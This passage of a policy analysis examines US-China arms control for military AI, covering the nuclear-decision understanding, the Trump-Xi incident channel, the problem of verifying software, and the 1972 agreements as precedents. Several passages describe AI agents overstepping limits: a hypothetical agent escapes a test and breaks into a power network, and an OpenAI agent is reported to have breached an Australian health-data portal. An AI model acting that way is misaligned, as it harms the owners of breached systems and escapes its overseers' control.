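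The declarations seem unlikely to keep China behind, because they do not limit how many drones a country can build or how capable its models can be, and they contain no penalties. Testing a weapon properly takes time, but it also produces a better weapon. American controls on chip exports are meant to preserve a lead, but they are national laws, separate from the summits.

The American refusal to sign the declaration in A Coruña is the best evidence against the complaint that these rules protect an American lead. If they did, the United States should have been keen to sign. Jin himself attributed the refusal to Washington's fear that rules would slow its progress and erode its lead. The same declaration could help the United States in some ways and hinder it in others, but Jin did not explain why the help would matter more.

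Jin's remaining explanation applies to both countries, whichever is ahead. Military AI is secret, so neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise, and each would fear being the only one to hold back. A soldier who captured an enemy drone might need weeks to find out whether its software could choose targets by itself, and the next update could add or remove that ability.

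## Can the two countries agree on limits while they compete?

The one clear agreement between China and the United States on military AI is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was easy to accept because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision. They could probably agree on other limits if each side could check for itself that the other was complying, but most limits on software can't be checked that way.

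### The nuclear understanding of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. These talks took place only once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when officials discussed technical risks and global governance, according to a chronology by China's state broadcaster CCTV.

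In separate accounts of their meeting in Lima, both governments said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. They did not sign any document at the meeting.

The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If warning software reported 40 incoming missiles with 98 per cent confidence, the president would have perhaps ten minutes to respond. A human would still decide, but almost entirely on the basis of the software's report. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further than the understanding, promising to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, which would include warning. The omission of warning from the understanding is becoming more important because, according to the Pentagon,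 China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch its missiles before an enemy's arrive.

Biden and Xi also left out software that supports decisions in conventional war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If American planning software recommended bombing a DF-26 base to protect a carrier, Chinese commanders might think the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces.

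American forces came close to a serious mistake of this kind in 2026. CCTV, citing a CNN report of 19 September, said that an intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Human control prevented the mistake only because officers checked the intelligence again while the forces were preparing to board the ship, and found that AI had helped to produce it.

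The two governments did not define "control" or create a way to check that each was maintaining it. Neither has publicly withdrawn from the understanding, and CCTV still listed it in October 2026 among the steps the two countries had taken together. The United States voted in 2025 against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, which raises some doubt but does not cancel its promise to China.

### What Trump and Xi have added

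Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 mainly to settle a trade dispute. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises on fentanyl, rare earths and computer chips.

AI returned to the agenda in May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold official talks on it. They also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that normally refers to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* judged that the phrase was as much about politics and economics as about nuclear weapons. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and gain time.

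In Washington that September, Trump and Xi set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

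Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. A prompt alert could help convince China that this was an accident. But if American officials considered the breach too small to report, China might discover it and take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche gave a similar warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes.

Alerts also depend on someone noticing the problem first. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026, but OpenAI did not discover the breach until August and did not tell Australia until 10 September. This delay occurred even though Australia is an American ally and the company had no military secrets to protect.

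It is unclear whether the channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, said on CCTV in early October that he understood it was already running. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times also reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

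Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

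Under the narrow version, a general could order an attack and let 500 drones choose their own targets, because a human would have launched the operation. The broad version would forbid such drones, which the Pentagon's directive allows after senior officials have reviewed them. Bessent was describing the narrow version when he said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, which the broad version would greatly affect.

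The Chinese government has not confirmed either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", but does not mention weapons, military operations or an agreement on them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The evidence for a new military agreement is therefore mainly the account of one American official who is not responsible for the armed forces.

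The two militaries hold their own talks through a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither this American account nor the Chinese defence ministry's, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions AI. In September the militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026)). By mid-November disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations, according to the Russian magazine Profil, which cited the South China Morning Post.

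An accident involving military AI could fall outside both channels. Bessent described one as a way to report incidents involving each country's AI models, while the other deals with encounters between armed forces. A channel is also useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

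### Why software is hard to check

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. The count would almost certainly still be correct a day later, because adding a warhead took specialists and heavy equipment.

A software update can quickly change how much a drone does without human control. Suppose two countries ban drones that attack without human approval, and one of them has 10,000 drones. If it secretly alters 100 of them by adding a physical part, inspectors who examine 300 drones at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the alteration needs only a software update, the country can wait until the inspectors have left and send it to all 10,000 drones overnight, so the inspectors would find nothing however many drones they examined.

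Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. Inspectors could record the hash of the approved software without reading the software, then compare it with the hash of the drone's software on later visits. But they would have to trust that the second hash came from the program the drone actually runs, and they could not rule out that another version was being stored for use in a war.

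Inspectors who read the software would learn military secrets. To find out when a drone attacks, they might have to study how it recognises a ship, which would also show them how to fool it. If an American inspector learned that a PLA program relied heavily on the shape of a destroyer's mast, the US Navy could disguise its masts. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many arms agreements fail because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal enough to help an attacker.

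Many models also have both civilian and military uses. A program that finds ships in satellite pictures can help a rescue service or a missile unit. Banning the program would therefore be unreasonable, but it would be almost impossible for outsiders to check whether an army was obeying limits on how it used the program.

Some researchers have proposed monitoring hardware instead. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips in data centres should save occasional snapshots of any model they are training. A developer would tell inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would check this against the snapshots. The method could reveal a secret attempt to train a very large model, but it would do little to detect a small program that recognises warships, because training one takes far fewer chips.

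In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested limiting the physical features of weapons where limits on their software would be impossible to verify. For instance, a treaty could limit how many long-range drones each side keeps within reach of Taiwan. Satellites could count at least some of them, and the limit would still constrain both sides after a software update. But China might have little reason to accept a limit on weapons it can make in larger numbers than the United States can.

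### Two agreements from 1972

In 1972, in the middle of their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements to prevent incidents at sea and to ban biological weapons. The agreement on incidents at sea largely worked, but the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban from the start.

American and Soviet warships followed and harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 two Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* and crashed into the sea. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two navies promised not to aim their guns at each other's ships or fly simulated attacks against them, to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby, and to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

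Incidents became less frequent. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said there were far fewer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably wasn't the only cause, because relations had improved in other ways too. But the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and during the tense early 1980s, so they did not depend on good relations between the two governments.

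The Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it had no inspections. The United States had already given up its own programme, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

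| | Incidents at sea | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who would notice a violation | The other ship's crew, immediately | Possibly nobody for years |
| What a country gained by cheating | Very little | A weapon its rival had given up |
| Link with civilian activity | Easy to tell apart | Same laboratories and equipment as medicine |
| Where complaints went | An annual meeting between the navies | The UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto |

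The potential gain from cheating probably mattered as much as how easily a rival could detect it. A captain who aimed his guns at an American ship endangered his own crew and gained no lasting advantage. Soviet leaders thought that secret biological weapons might be useful in a major war, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Most limits on autonomous weapons would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, because violations are hard to detect and could help win a battle.

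Even the naval agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Soviet coastal waters in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. China and the United States have a similar disagreement about much larger areas. They have held talks on safety at sea since 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters in 2014, but in December 2020 the PLA did not turn up for a scheduled meeting. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, however carefully the ships behave, and Chinese officials have compared safety rules for such encounters to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

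### What would the current proposals achieve?

*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) collects many of the practical proposals. Most are confidence-building measures, which are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings and do not limit how many weapons a country has.

**Notice of tests.** Each side would warn the other before a large trial of autonomous ships or aircraft. China gave the United States similar notice in September 2024 before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. With notice, American officers would be less likely to mistake a trial of 300 drones near Taiwan for the start of an invasion. Notice would not reveal what the drones' software could do, and neither side could detect a test run entirely in a simulator. Either side could also use a false notice to disguise an attack, so the other would still have to keep watching.

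**An incidents agreement for uncrewed vehicles.** In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. An agreement could settle who may recover a drone, how close it may come to a crewed ship and which vessel must give way. These rules would cover what a vehicle does, so a ship's crew could see a violation without knowing whether a person or a program was steering. This proposal is the most like the 1972 naval agreement and is probably the best place to start.

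Such an agreement would still be harder to keep than the original. A captain may be less careful about ramming a drone than about colliding with another warship, which would endanger his own sailors. The two governments would also have to set aside their dispute over who may operate where. They could do this by agreeing that the rules apply everywhere without affecting either side's legal claims.

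The two countries could agree that autonomous vessels must show a special light or transmit a signal, much as ships already show lights when they cannot manoeuvre. The captain of a nearby ship would then know why the vessel was not answering the radio and could keep clear. But a marking would not help either side verify the software, and either could switch the signal off in a war. A marking might also encourage an opponent to seize the vessel, since nobody would be on board to resist.

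**Shared testing standards.** The two militaries could explain how they test AI, for example whether they test it under jamming or on images its developers never used. This would help prevent accidents without revealing the test results, but it wouldn't show whether either military followed the standards it published.

Some Americans would also object to making Chinese weapons more reliable. But in the early 1960s, American officials deliberately told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. The United States reportedly refused to share the same technology with China in the 1990s, partly because sharing it might reveal too much about American warheads. The case for sharing is strongest for systems whose failure could start a war, and much weaker for a program that helps a missile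 hit an American ship.

**Limits on nuclear command.** The two governments could extend Biden and Xi's understanding to the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons. They could promise that a person would check any AI-generated warning before it reached their leaders, or that neither would use AI to attack the other's nuclear command networks. Both promises would be hard to verify. But both governments want to avoid a nuclear war caused by a false alarm, so each would have a reason to keep the first promise even without verification. The second would be harder to keep, because nuclear and conventional orders may travel through the same network, and an army trying to paralyse its enemy's conventional command could disrupt nuclear command too.

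Horowitz and Scharre also proposed banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vessels. This looks easier to verify because inspectors can see a cockpit, but the US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber so it could fly with or without a crew.

**Unofficial dialogues.** Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met regularly since 2019 to discuss AI and security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the early meetings. The participants worked on a shared glossary because a word like "autonomous" has a much narrower meaning in China's official papers than in the Pentagon's directive. Leading AI scientists from China and Western countries have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, mainly to discuss civilian models.

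These groups cannot detect a violation or commit either government to anything, but they can work through a problem in detail without requiring an official to make a concession. Chinese participants usually stay close to their government's position, which limits how freely they can talk but makes officials more likely to hear their conclusions. The groups could usefully draft a list of incidents that each government should report, with a deadline for each, because Trump and Xi created their channel without such a list. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
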